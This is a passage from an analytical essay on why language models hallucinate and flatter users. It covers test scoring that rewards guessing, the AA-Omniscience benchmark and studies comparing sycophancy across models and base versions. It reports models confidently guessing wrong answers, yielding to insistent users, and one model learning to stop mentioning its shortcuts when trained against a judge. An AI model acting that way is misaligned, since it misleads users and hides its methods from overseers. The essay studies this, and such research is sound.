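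Other rankings have since adopted similar corrections. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that adjusts for length, formatting and loading time. As more rankings do this, long answers will do less to raise a company's public ranking, but its models will still learn to write them if the scores used in training favour length.

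## Tests that began to penalise wrong answers

Most tests of knowledge don't deduct points for wrong answers, so a model that doesn't know a fact can score better by guessing than by *abstaining* (saying "I don't know", for example). In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods *hallucinations*.

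Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that learning creates this habit of guessing and that incentives sustain it. If they are right, changing how tests score errors should change how often finished models guess, but not how often base models do. A prominent test made such a change in November 2025.

### Why text prediction produces falsehoods

The argument assumes training text that contains no errors. A model can learn spelling from examples because spelling follows patterns, but it can't work out a birthday it has never seen, because birthdays follow no pattern.

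To make this precise, Kalai and colleagues compare writing with an easier task, judging whether a statement is valid. Half the statements to judge are true ones from the text and half are random falsehoods. Any language model can serve as a judge if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible false statements. They prove that

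error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in judging) − |V|/|E| − δ

|V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and how often such statements occur in the text. Pre-training tends to make δ small, because a model with a large gap could predict text better just by rescaling its probabilities. A model that cannot distinguish a true birthday from 364 false ones will therefore also generate false ones.

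For facts without a pattern, the hallucination rate should be at least about the share of training facts that appear exactly once. This builds on Alan Turing's idea that the share of items seen once in a sample estimates the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthday statements in a text appear once, about 20% of further statements would concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen. A model that imitates the text would make such statements equally often and pick the right date one time in 365, so nearly 20% of its birthday statements would be false. The proved minimum is lower because of correction terms, which subtract about one percentage point with a billion training examples and 12 with a million.

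Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't remove the problem, since the proof allows for any number of abstentions. A model could avoid all errors by always abstaining, but it would predict text badly. The tendency to make false statements is a learning bias, as defined earlier, because pre-training recreates them whatever the tests reward.

Invented references fit the birthday argument poorly. Books and articles are usually mentioned in many places, so few should be facts seen only once, yet models are notorious for making them up. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in *Nature*. They reply that their result sets only a minimum, and that a neural network may be worse than a database at storing titles. This reply is consistent with the theorem, but it is a much vaguer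 explanation for one of the best-known kinds of hallucination.

### Why later training may leave the guessing in place

A finished model does not have to hallucinate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Kalai and colleagues, describes a trivial system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know". Vempala, one of the paper's four authors, said in a talk of the same title that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero.

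"Why Language Models Hallucinate" blames the persistence of hallucinations on how tests are scored. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or no answer, so even a guess with a tiny chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper scored answers this way. The tenth, WildBench, could give some credit for admitting uncertainty, though possibly less than for a mediocre answer containing hallucinations.

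Test scores matter because developers consult them when choosing training data, methods and which versions to release. Scores that count only correct answers can mislead them. On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained, but it also answered slightly fewer questions correctly. A developer who looked only at the number of correct answers would have preferred o4-mini.

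### What an error should cost

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and an error costs L points. A model that is right with probability q expects to score

q − (1 − q)L

by answering. This is positive only if q is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, the test should therefore set L = t/(1 − t). For t = 0.75, that is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2, a slip that the *Nature* version corrects.)

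| Cost of an error | Answering pays above | Expected score at 60% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | −1.0 |

A model that is 60% confident in its answer should give it if an error loses 1 point and abstain if an error loses 3. Penalties like these are old, and some university entrance exams use them. Kalai and colleagues add two proposals. They argue that the question itself should state the penalty, and that the main tests should adopt it, because few people look at separate hallucination tests.

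The *Nature* paper tries this on four models. To reduce hallucination, each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. The table compares ordinary accuracy with the average score when the question stated a rule equivalent to a 1-point penalty for a wrong answer.

| | Accuracy, normal | Accuracy, with check | Penalised score, normal | Penalised score, with check |
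|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check lowers every model's accuracy and raises every model's penalised score, so which variant a developer would keep depends on the scoring rule. This is selection in the sense used here. But the experiment involved no training under either rule, so it doesn't measure how strongly real developers respond.

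### Objections

Some commentators think the argument is less original than it sounds. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes the diagnosis as familiar and says the new part is the claim that different scoring could fix the problem. Kalai and colleagues themselves say that others had already noticed the flaw in right-or-wrong grading.

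A more serious objection is that tests may not be the reward that matters. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) pairs Kalai and colleagues' account with DeVilling's argument that training on human feedback rewards assured, fluent assertion over justified belief. If people prefer confident answers, changing how tests are scored would not remove that reward, just as Arena's style control did not remove voters' taste for length. Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which training on human feedback reduced hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. This only partly answers the objection, because raters can recognise a popular myth much more easily than a wrong date in an obscure biography. Kalai and colleagues also reprint OpenAI's charts showing that GPT-4's confidence matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less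 closely afterwards, but either test scores or human feedback could have caused that change.

The paper also doesn't measure how much each cause contributes. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that the earlier paper names two causes, inability to recall a fact and the reward for not abstaining, but analyses the training objective without separating them in an experiment. The 2026 study tries to separate them by using questions about obscure but real items and questions that have no answer. A model is about equally unable to recall either, but the honest response differs. The study presents this work as a complement to the theory, not a refutation.

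*Innovation* (2026) points out an oddity in Kalai and Vempala's 2024 theory, which the argument builds on. The theory defines a "fact" as anything the source of the training text could contain, so a model trained on Wikipedia counts as hallucinating if it says something true that Wikipedia omits. The 2025 paper largely avoids this by letting the errors be any set of plausible falsehoods.

### AA-Omniscience

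The change in scoring came from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and publishes rankings. It announced a new test on 16 November 2025, about ten weeks after the OpenAI paper. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, cite that paper as a reason for the design. The test had 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. Models get no web search or other tools, and the prompt tells them that abstaining is better than answering wrongly. The main score is

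100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

A wrong answer subtracts as much from the score as a correct answer adds, so answering raises a model's expected score only when its chance of being right is above 50%. Abstentions and partly correct answers count as zero. At launch, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that abstained from every question would have come fourth.

In January 2026 Artificial Analysis added the test to its Intelligence Index, which combines several tests into an overall ranking. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the index doesn't use the score above. It currently gives 10% of its weight to accuracy and 5% to the *non-hallucination rate*, which is 1 minus the hallucination rate:

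hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + unanswered)

This is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly. It is close to a direct measure of confident guessing.

Together, the two components discourage guessing more than the main score does. If c is a model's accuracy and h its hallucination rate, answering one more question instead of abstaining raises its expected index score only if its confidence exceeds 1/(3 − 2c − h). For GPT-5 at launch, with c = 0.39 and h = 0.81, that is 71%. For a model with 79% accuracy and errors on 12% of questions, even replacing an abstention with a correct answer slightly lowers the index, because the same errors then make up a larger share of the questions it didn't answer correctly.

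But this part of the index is small. A model that cut its hallucination rate from 88% to 4% without losing accuracy would gain 4.2 points out of 100. Another tenth of the index comes from HLE-Diamond, a difficult exam that does not penalise wrong answers.

### Fewer errors through knowledge or through abstention

The share of questions a model gets wrong equals (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate. This share can fall because the model answers more questions correctly or because it abstains on more of the questions it would otherwise get wrong. The table compares an earlier and a later model from each of four companies.

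| Model | Results from | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Errors, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | Nov 2025 | 39% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | Apr 2026 | 57% | Nearly 90% | About 38% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Nov 2025 | 36% | About 49% | 31% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Dec 2026 | 79% | About 57% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 2025 | 53% | 88% | 41% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Dec 2026 | At most 66% | 4% | At most 4% |
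| Grok 4 | Nov 2025 | 39% | 64% | 39% |
| Grok 4.20 | Apr 2026 | Not known | 17% or 22% | At most 22% |

The 2025 figures come from Jackson and colleagues, except Gemini 3 Pro's, which come from The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. GPT-5.5's figures come from the blog Live in the Future, Grok 4.20's two rates from Artificial Analysis, and the December results from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The error shares and both Claude models' hallucination rates are calculated from the published accuracy and scores. The limit on Gemini 4 Argon's accuracy is inferred from its absence from the top three, where the lowest score was 64.

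OpenAI's and Anthropic's models improved because they had more knowledge. If Claude Fable 5.2 had kept the older model's hallucination rate of 49%, its higher accuracy alone would have cut errors to about 10%, slightly below the actual 12%. GPT-5.5 also had far more knowledge than GPT-5 but was, if anything, more likely to guess when it lacked an answer.

Google's models improved mainly by abstaining more. Even at 66% accuracy, a model with Gemini 3 Pro's hallucination rate would have answered 30% of questions wrongly, rather than 4%. Grok 4.20 also abstained on a far larger share of the questions it didn't answer correctly than Grok 4 did.

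A model can get a low hallucination rate without knowing much, by declining to answer nearly every question. In mid-2026 the lowest rate Artificial Analysis listed, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

### Did the new rule cause the change?

Google's models provide the best evidence that hallucination rates fell after a test began to penalise wrong answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, both trained before the test appeared, each had a hallucination rate of 88%. In early 2026, Artificial Analysis listed their successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a lower hallucination rate but no gain in knowledge, as its accuracy was almost the same as Gemini 3 Pro's (55% against 56%).

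OpenAI's models are evidence against a general effect. GPT-5.5 still guessed nearly nine times out of ten. It came out in April 2026, five months after the new test and more than seven after OpenAI's own researchers published the diagnosis. OpenAI may have begun training it too early to respond, or may have cared more about other scores. Anthropic's rate of guessing was comparatively low before the test existed and has not clearly fallen since. All four companies faced the same public rule, so their own priorities must explain much of the difference between them, as with answer length on Arena.

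Some developers were already discouraging guesses before the new test. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a post about the 2025 paper, says GPT-5 hallucinated significantly less than earlier models. GPT-5-mini, which frequently abstained on SimpleQA, also predates the new test. OpenAI's published rules already ranked giving no answer above giving a wrong one. Google may have had a similar internal target that took effect only with Gemini 3.1 Pro. User complaints may also have contributed, though nobody has published figures that would show this.

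AA-Omniscience doesn't allow web search, so search can't explain the changes in the table. Search probably reduces errors in the products people use, but Kalai and colleagues point out that ordinary scoring still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing.

A more troublesome alternative explanation is that models have become better at following instructions. A model can follow the prompt's instruction to abstain when unsure without having become more cautious in general. In the *Nature* experiment, stating the penalty in the question raised Grok 4's average penalised score from 0.02 to 0.22 with no retraining. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state how serious an error would be, so Gemini 4 Argon's 4% may be a poor guide to how often it guesses in ordinary conversation.

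The comparison is also weak. It has two models per company, and only Google's series includes an earlier generation to show the trend before the rule changed. Artificial Analysis replaced its grading model in January and August 2026, which may be why Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 53% to 56% between two sets of results. In October the company cut the test to 3,000 questions, dropping those that had become too easy, and warned that new scores aren't directly comparable with old ones. A change of questions could hardly explain a fall from 88% to 4%, but it could easily explain the difference between Anthropic's 49% and 57%. Grok 4.20 and Gemini 4 Argon are in the table because they had some of the lowest hallucination rates on the list, so the table probably overstates how much the typical model changed.

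Artificial Analysis could settle part of this by running the older models on the current questions with the current grader, once with the instruction to abstain and once without. If Google's newer models guess less even without the instruction, their underlying tendency to guess has changed. Even if these tests showed when guessing fell, explaining why would require a developer's account of what it rewarded and when.

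The fall at Google rules out the idea that training makes finished models guess at a high rate whatever developers do. It does not test the other half of the prediction. If Kalai and colleagues are right, every newly pre-trained Gemini makes false statements about rare facts again, and Google has to teach it to abstain each time. Researchers could check this on open-weight models by putting the same obscure questions to successive base models and their finished versions. The base models should make more errors on facts that appear less often in the training text, even as the finished models learn to abstain. The training text would also have to be free of old chatbot answers, to rule out carry-over from earlier models.

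## Flattery across companies and model versions

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, the economists Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) compared more than a hundred models. They found that every model leaned towards agreeing with the user, and that newer models did so about as much as older ones. A learning bias shared by all language models would produce this pattern. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest another explanation, which is that users want roughly the same amount of agreement from every company.

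### A hundred models and sixty messages

Conlon and Schwardmann wrote 60 opening messages, two for each of 30 decisions that economists often study. In one message, the user has $3, can send any part of it to a stranger, and is leaning towards sending a substantial amount. In the other message for that decision, the user is leaning towards sending little or nothing. The researchers sent each message to 102 models from 17 companies, always with the same system prompt. Claude Sonnet 4 then counted the arguments for and against the user's leaning in each first reply.

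Pairing the messages keeps a model's own opinions out of the score. Suppose a model always gives three arguments for generosity and one against. Then 75% of its arguments support the generous user and 25% support the stingy user, for an average of 50%. A model can score above 50% only if its arguments change with the user's leaning.

All 102 models scored above 50%. Among models released since 2024, the supporting share fell by 0.24 percentage points a year, which could easily be chance (p = 0.766). The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1.8 to +1.4 points a year, so the data rule out a steep trend but not a rise or fall of about three points over two and a half years. The few earlier models were moderately less sycophantic.

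Companies could make their models much more flattering than this. When Conlon and Schwardmann told a chatbot to help people feel confident in their leaning, the supporting share in its conversations rose from 62% to 77%. In first replies to the 60 messages, none of the 102 models was as sycophantic as that chatbot.

In 26.9% of cases the rater found no argument on either side, and Conlon and Schwardmann scored those cases as 50%. This pulls every model's score towards 50% and could hide a trend. Suppose older models gave no arguments in 40% of cases and newer ones in 15%, and both groups scored 60% overall. Where they did give arguments, the older models would have supported the user 67% of the time and the newer ones 62%, but the overall score would show no change.

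Conlon and Schwardmann also switched the rater from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 for models they added after April 2026, because Anthropic had retired Sonnet 4 from its developer interface. If Sonnet 4.5 finds more opposing arguments in the same text, the newest models will look less sycophantic than they are. Four research assistants checked some of Sonnet 4's ratings of the experiment's conversations. They agreed with it in 79% of cases about whether an argument appeared, and with one another in 73%, so its ratings seem reasonable.

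The sample also omits models that companies had already withdrawn, such as the April 2025 version of GPT-4o. The shared system prompt described "a friendly conversation", which may have encouraged every model to agree a little more.

### Three generations of Gemini

In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) found more variation within one company. In late 2025 he sent 350 prompts to eight versions of Google's Gemini from three generations. A Gemini model scored the replies from 1 (neutral) to 5 (enthusiastic validation of something false or harmful). He ran each prompt once with no added instruction, once with a short instruction to put truth above agreement, and once with a longer reasoning procedure.

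| Gemini generation | Average, all conditions | Average, no added instruction | Flash model only, all conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.43 | 1.90 | 1.43 |
| 2.5 | 1.83 | 2.64 | 1.71 |
| 3.0 | 1.48 | 2.01 | 1.53 |

The second column better reflects the models' default behaviour, because the added instructions reduced sycophancy in every generation and narrowed the differences. Part of the rise in the first column occurred because the 2.0 group had no Pro model, and 2.5 Pro was more sycophantic than 2.5 Flash. Among the Flash models alone, the rise from 2.0 to 2.5 is 0.28 points instead of 0.40.

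Keough did not record which model scored each reply, and his software could switch judges when it reached a usage limit. But a change of judge probably didn't cause the rise. Keough had DeepSeek V3 rescore some of the replies, and in the one batch that covered all three generations, the Gemini judge was stricter than DeepSeek by about half a point for each generation.

The check against human raters is much weaker. Keough was one of the five raters, and three others were his relatives. On the 73 replies they rated, the judge's severity scores correlated with theirs at only 0.23. The prompts also recur across models and conditions, so Keough estimates that the confidence intervals should be more than twice as wide as the ones he prints. The rise and fall holds up in a test that allows for the repeated prompts, but the exact averages deserve little weight.

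### Eight models under pressure

Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tested eight models from seven companies in longer conversations. Another AI model plays the user, who sends five messages and may repeat a request, cite personal experience or push back. In one example, a user anxious about a performance review presses the model to justify manipulating test data. A judge model reads the whole conversation and fails it if any reply yields to the user without good reason or praises the user too much, even in a single clause.

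Failure rates ranged from 26.2% for xAI's Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. All eight models failed less often when the system prompt told them to prioritise accuracy. Gemini's rate dropped to 7.4%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went from 27.4% to 3.1%. Kimi K3 had the highest remaining rate, at 22.3%.

The accuracy prompt also made the models colder. In a separate set of conversations, Gemini ignored or distorted what the user had said about their feelings or situation in 41.8% of cases, up from 5.5%. Pulipaka and colleagues then wrote a prompt that asked for both accuracy and warmth. It cut Gemini's sycophancy rate to 24.9%, and Gemini almost never ignored or distorted what users had said. This supports OpenAI's view that a company can reduce flattery without making a model cold, although Pulipaka and colleagues tuned the prompt to their own scoring rules.

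None of these rates estimates how often people encounter sycophancy in ordinary use. Pulipaka and colleagues built two versions of every scenario, and if DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed only one, they kept that one. This makes the test harder than a random set of scenarios, especially for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the eight models tested.

### Why the results differ

| | Conlon and Schwardmann | Keough | Pulipaka and colleagues |
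|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 60 messages about economic decisions | 350 prompts, including demands for praise | 390 conversations with a persistent user |
| What they score | First reply | Single reply | Five replies together |
| Unit | Share of arguments that support the user | Average severity, 1 to 5 | Share of conversations with any failure |

The sizes can't be compared directly. A supporting share of 60% doesn't mean that 60% of replies are sycophantic, and a model with a low average severity may still fail in many conversations. If a model had an independent 10% chance of failing in each reply, it would fail at least once in 41% of five-reply conversations (1 − 0.9⁵).

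In practice the failures aren't independent, because they build up under pressure. Pulipaka and colleagues found that 94% of the failures their judge cited came after the first reply. The most common was giving up a sound position because the user insisted. Conlon and Schwardmann's comparison of 102 models could not detect this, since no user replied to the models. It measures how far models lean towards a user at the start, so models could have become much better or worse at keeping a sound position without any change in that score.

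The directions don't really conflict either. A rise followed by a fall leaves little overall trend, and one company's rise may not show up in an average over 17. Google's change also depended on the topic. With no added instruction, the Gemini models declined or redirected 72% of demands for praise in generation 2.0, 43% in 2.5 and 63% in 3.0. On prompts with false factual assumptions, the corresponding rate stayed between 97% and 99% across all conditions. Conlon and Schwardmann's messages asked for advice about money, effort and fairness, so a model could have become more likely to call someone a genius without its score changing.

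So there is better evidence that all models are sycophantic than that the level of sycophancy has stayed the same. Every model tested showed some sycophancy, but the evidence for a stable level covers only one kind, in first replies.

### Do users want more flattery?

Conlon and Schwardmann also ran an experiment with about 1,500 US adults, who each made ten of the 30 decisions. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or first talked to a chatbot for about three minutes. Some chatbots had the ordinary system prompt, and others had the extra instruction to make people feel confident in their leaning. Participants did not know about this difference. They rated each conversation and chose whether to use the same chatbot again, knowing that the choice would take effect for a few of them.

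Participants rated the more sycophantic version 0.07 points lower for usefulness and 0.03 lower for enjoyment, both on five-point scales. They chose it again 1.5 percentage points less often, against an average of 65%. The evidence for this last difference is weak (p < 0.10), with a confidence interval from about three percentage points fewer to no difference. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 had a much larger effect, raising repeat choices by more than five percentage points.

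Earlier research seems to point the other way. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and co-authors found that people and the models trained on their preferences often chose well-written sycophantic answers, as Yang and colleagues recount. But people may like some agreement and still dislike getting more of it than they do now. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models are close to the level of sycophancy users like best. If every company adjusts its models towards that level, the models will all be similarly sycophantic and will stay that way until users' tastes change.

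### Constant demand looks like a learning bias

The two-step model can represent this idea if w depends on how common flattery already is. Suppose users like it best when 60% of responses flatter them, and let

w = 1 + 2(0.6 − p)

Flattering responses then have an advantage when p is below 60% and a disadvantage when it is above. Suppose also that learners copy perfectly (m = 0), so there is no learning bias at all. In the rival version, users don't care (w = 1), but learners rebuild the behaviour in half of cases and flatter in 60% of those. One company starts at 30% and another at 90%:

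| | Company starting at 30% | Company starting at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| After 5 generations, constant demand | 58% | 61% |
| After 5 generations, learning bias | 59% | 61% |

No realistic survey of released models could distinguish the two versions, even with more companies or more years, because both predict that every company's models end up near 60% and stay there.

The demand and learning-bias versions differ when conditions change. If users came to prefer a flattery rate of 40%, the rate would fall to 40% under the demand version but stay at 60% under the learning-bias version. In the return-from-zero test, flattery would come back only under the learning-bias version.

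A cheaper test would add a less sycophantic chatbot to Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment. They tested only an increase in sycophancy, and their result could mean that users like the present level best or that they want less flattery than they get. If users like the present level best, they would also choose the less sycophantic chatbot less often. If they want less flattery, they would choose it more often. The second result would count against the demand explanation, because companies would be supplying more flattery than users want. Something else would have to sustain it, such as a learning bias or a reward signal that overstates how much users enjoy agreement.

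Even then, the result would cover only brief advice about economic decisions. Participants were less interested in consulting the chatbot about moral decisions than about other decisions, and people who talk to a chatbot every evening may want something different from it. The protests over GPT-4o also suggest that users' tastes vary widely, and an average doesn't show that variation.

In Pulipaka and colleagues' results, Gemini 3.8 Flash fails more than twice as often as Grok 4.6 on the same scenarios. If the same level of demand or the same learning bias fixed the amount of sycophancy in every model, the two should fail at similar rates. The companies' own choices must therefore matter too, as they do for answer length and guessing. A common cause could still explain why every model has some sycophancy.

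### Sycophancy before post-training

A base model has only learned to predict text, so users' approval can't have shaped it except through text that other models wrote. Sycophancy in base models would therefore be evidence that users' demand for flattery isn't the only cause.

The early findings conflict. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Ethan Perez and co-authors (not the group that ran the telephone-game experiments) gave models a short biography of a user with particular opinions, then asked a question on which people disagree. According to Yao and colleagues, large base models already tended to give the user's opinion, and training on human feedback neither increased nor removed this tendency. In 2023, other researchers found the same tendency in large base versions of Google's PaLM, and instruction training increased it. But OpenAI's base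 models showed little or no sycophancy when the blogger nostalgebraist repeated part of the 2022 test on them.

These old results have one advantage over newer ones because Perez's models and PaLM predate ChatGPT. They can't have learned to agree with users from ChatGPT transcripts on the web, as a base model from 2025 could have.

Yang and colleagues tested more recent base models and their finished versions. In this table, the first figure in each cell is for the base model and the second for the released one:

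| Test | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer when challenged | 65.9% → 42.6% | 78.4% → 67.9% | 59.0% → 45.7% |
| Agrees with the user's opinion | 71.4% → 91.7% | 71.6% → 93.5% | 72.1% → 93.5% |
| Social flattery | 41.2% → 74.5% | 52.9% → 86.8% | 47.5% → 74.0% |

All three base models show all three behaviours, but post-training reduced one and increased the others. The opinion test offers two answers, so if users were evenly split, a model that ignored the user would agree with them about half the time. Compared with that baseline, the base models' agreement rate of 71% or 72% shows a moderate tendency, and the released models' rate of 92% to 94% shows a very strong one.

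The first row seems to contradict Yao and colleagues, who found that base models rarely give up an answer when a user merely objects. But Yang and colleagues' simulated user also claims expertise and offers justifications and citations, which may sway a base model when a mere objection would not. Base models' less stable answers may also contribute.

Sycophancy in a base model doesn't establish a learning bias, because the model may only be copying the agreement in its training text. Researchers could check by comparing how often a base model agrees with the other speaker to how often people do in the same kinds of exchange. They could start with the human answers in Yang and colleagues' test of social flattery, which can be scored by the same judge as the models' answers, although those human answers aren't a sample of the training text.

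### Flattery that models pass to one another

The 102 models are also not independent evidence. Developers train new models on text from existing ones, often from other companies, so a habit can spread from one company's models to another's.

Sycophancy can pass from one model to another even when the training text looks harmless. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied training on pairs of answers, where one model writes the preferred answer and another writes the rejected one. The new model's sycophancy depended on how sycophantic the first model was relative to the second. The rate of sycophantic agreement in OLMo 3 7B more than doubled during this stage of training. A developer could therefore pass on flattery even after filtering it out of the pairs.

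Yang and colleagues found much smaller increases at the same stage of the same model, at most four percentage points on their tests. The two groups measured different kinds of sycophancy, so both results may be right. Yang and colleagues also searched the training data using an internal pattern that accompanies sycophancy. In every model family, the four datasets that activated it most were all fine-tuning datasets. They argue that developers' choices of data may be more responsible for sycophancy than users' preferences. If so, the immediate cause need not be current demand or a learning bias.

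Shapira and colleagues derive a correction to preference training that could help separate these causes. It stops sycophancy from rising above the starting model's level while keeping the result as close as possible to what the training would normally produce. If a developer applied it and the finished model was still as sycophantic as its competitors, demand for flattery acting through preference training couldn't be the reason. The developer would then have to look for the cause in the fine-tuning data and the base model.

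### When the model or the judge changes

All these comparisons assume that a named model stays the same between tests and behaves the same way for researchers as for the public. *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, a study from April 2026, found that neither assumption held for ChatGPT.

In October 2025 the researchers ran 56 conversations in which an AI model played a user drawn towards delusions or conspiracy theories. They tested GPT-4o and GPT-5, each through ChatGPT and through the developer interface that most researchers use. Two research assistants graded every reply for sycophancy, reinforcement of delusions and other behaviours. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour through the developer interface as in ChatGPT, while GPT-5 showed somewhat less through the developer interface than in ChatGPT. Someone who used only the developer interface would therefore have greatly overstated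 how much ChatGPT improved between the two models. ChatGPT still improved about threefold, but with GPT-5 it averaged nearly one instance of sycophancy per reply.

The researchers also compared their results with an August run of the same 14 opening prompts, graded by the same version of GPT-5. In August, the GPT-5 chat model in the developer interface had shown about ten times as much bad behaviour as good. In October the ratio was roughly the reverse. GPT-4o's results had hardly changed, so a change in the test is unlikely to explain the difference. More likely, OpenAI had changed the GPT-5 chat model. The model's name in the interface ended in "latest", and OpenAI could release a new version under the same name.

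The 102-model comparison places each model at its release date, so if a company has altered a model since then, its score applies to a later version. Conlon and Schwardmann collected some replies from ChatGPT itself and found it about as sycophantic as OpenAI's models accessed through the developer interface. But they tested other companies' models only through developer interfaces.

A change of judge is easier to handle if researchers keep the replies. They can split an apparent change into two parts:

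change in score = (new model − old model, both scored by the new judge) + (new judge − old judge, both scoring the old model)

Suppose the old judge gave an old model a sycophancy score of 62%, and the new judge gives a new model the same score. If the new judge gives the old model's replies only 58%, sycophancy has risen by four points, and the original scores match only because the new judge is stricter. Conlon and Schwardmann could check this by having Sonnet 4.5 score all the replies they collected before the switch.

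Using one judge model throughout avoids differences between judges, but companies retire commercial models, so a commercial judge may become unavailable. Pulipaka and colleagues chose a judge and a simulated user whose weights anyone can download, so others can keep using both. They also kept the scenarios the same, although the simulated user still adapts to each reply. When the whole test was repeated, a model's sycophancy rate changed by three to five points, so a smaller difference between two models is weak evidence that one is more sycophantic.

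Saved replies don't help when researchers devise a better test, because the old models never answered the new prompts. Researchers can test the April 2025 version of GPT-4o on Pulipaka and colleagues' scenarios only if OpenAI still has the weights and lets them use it. Developers could give researchers access to dated versions after retiring them, along with the system prompts and settings used at the time in ChatGPT or similar products. Researchers could then run the same test on the base models and on every version from before and after a known change in rewards.

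One weakness of a fixed test is that developers can train on it. Pulipaka and colleagues ask that nobody use their judge as a reward signal, because a model would learn to satisfy the judge's interpretation of the rules, much as Google's model learned to stop mentioning its shortcuts. They have published all 500 scenarios, so a comparison meant to last for years would also need some private ones.
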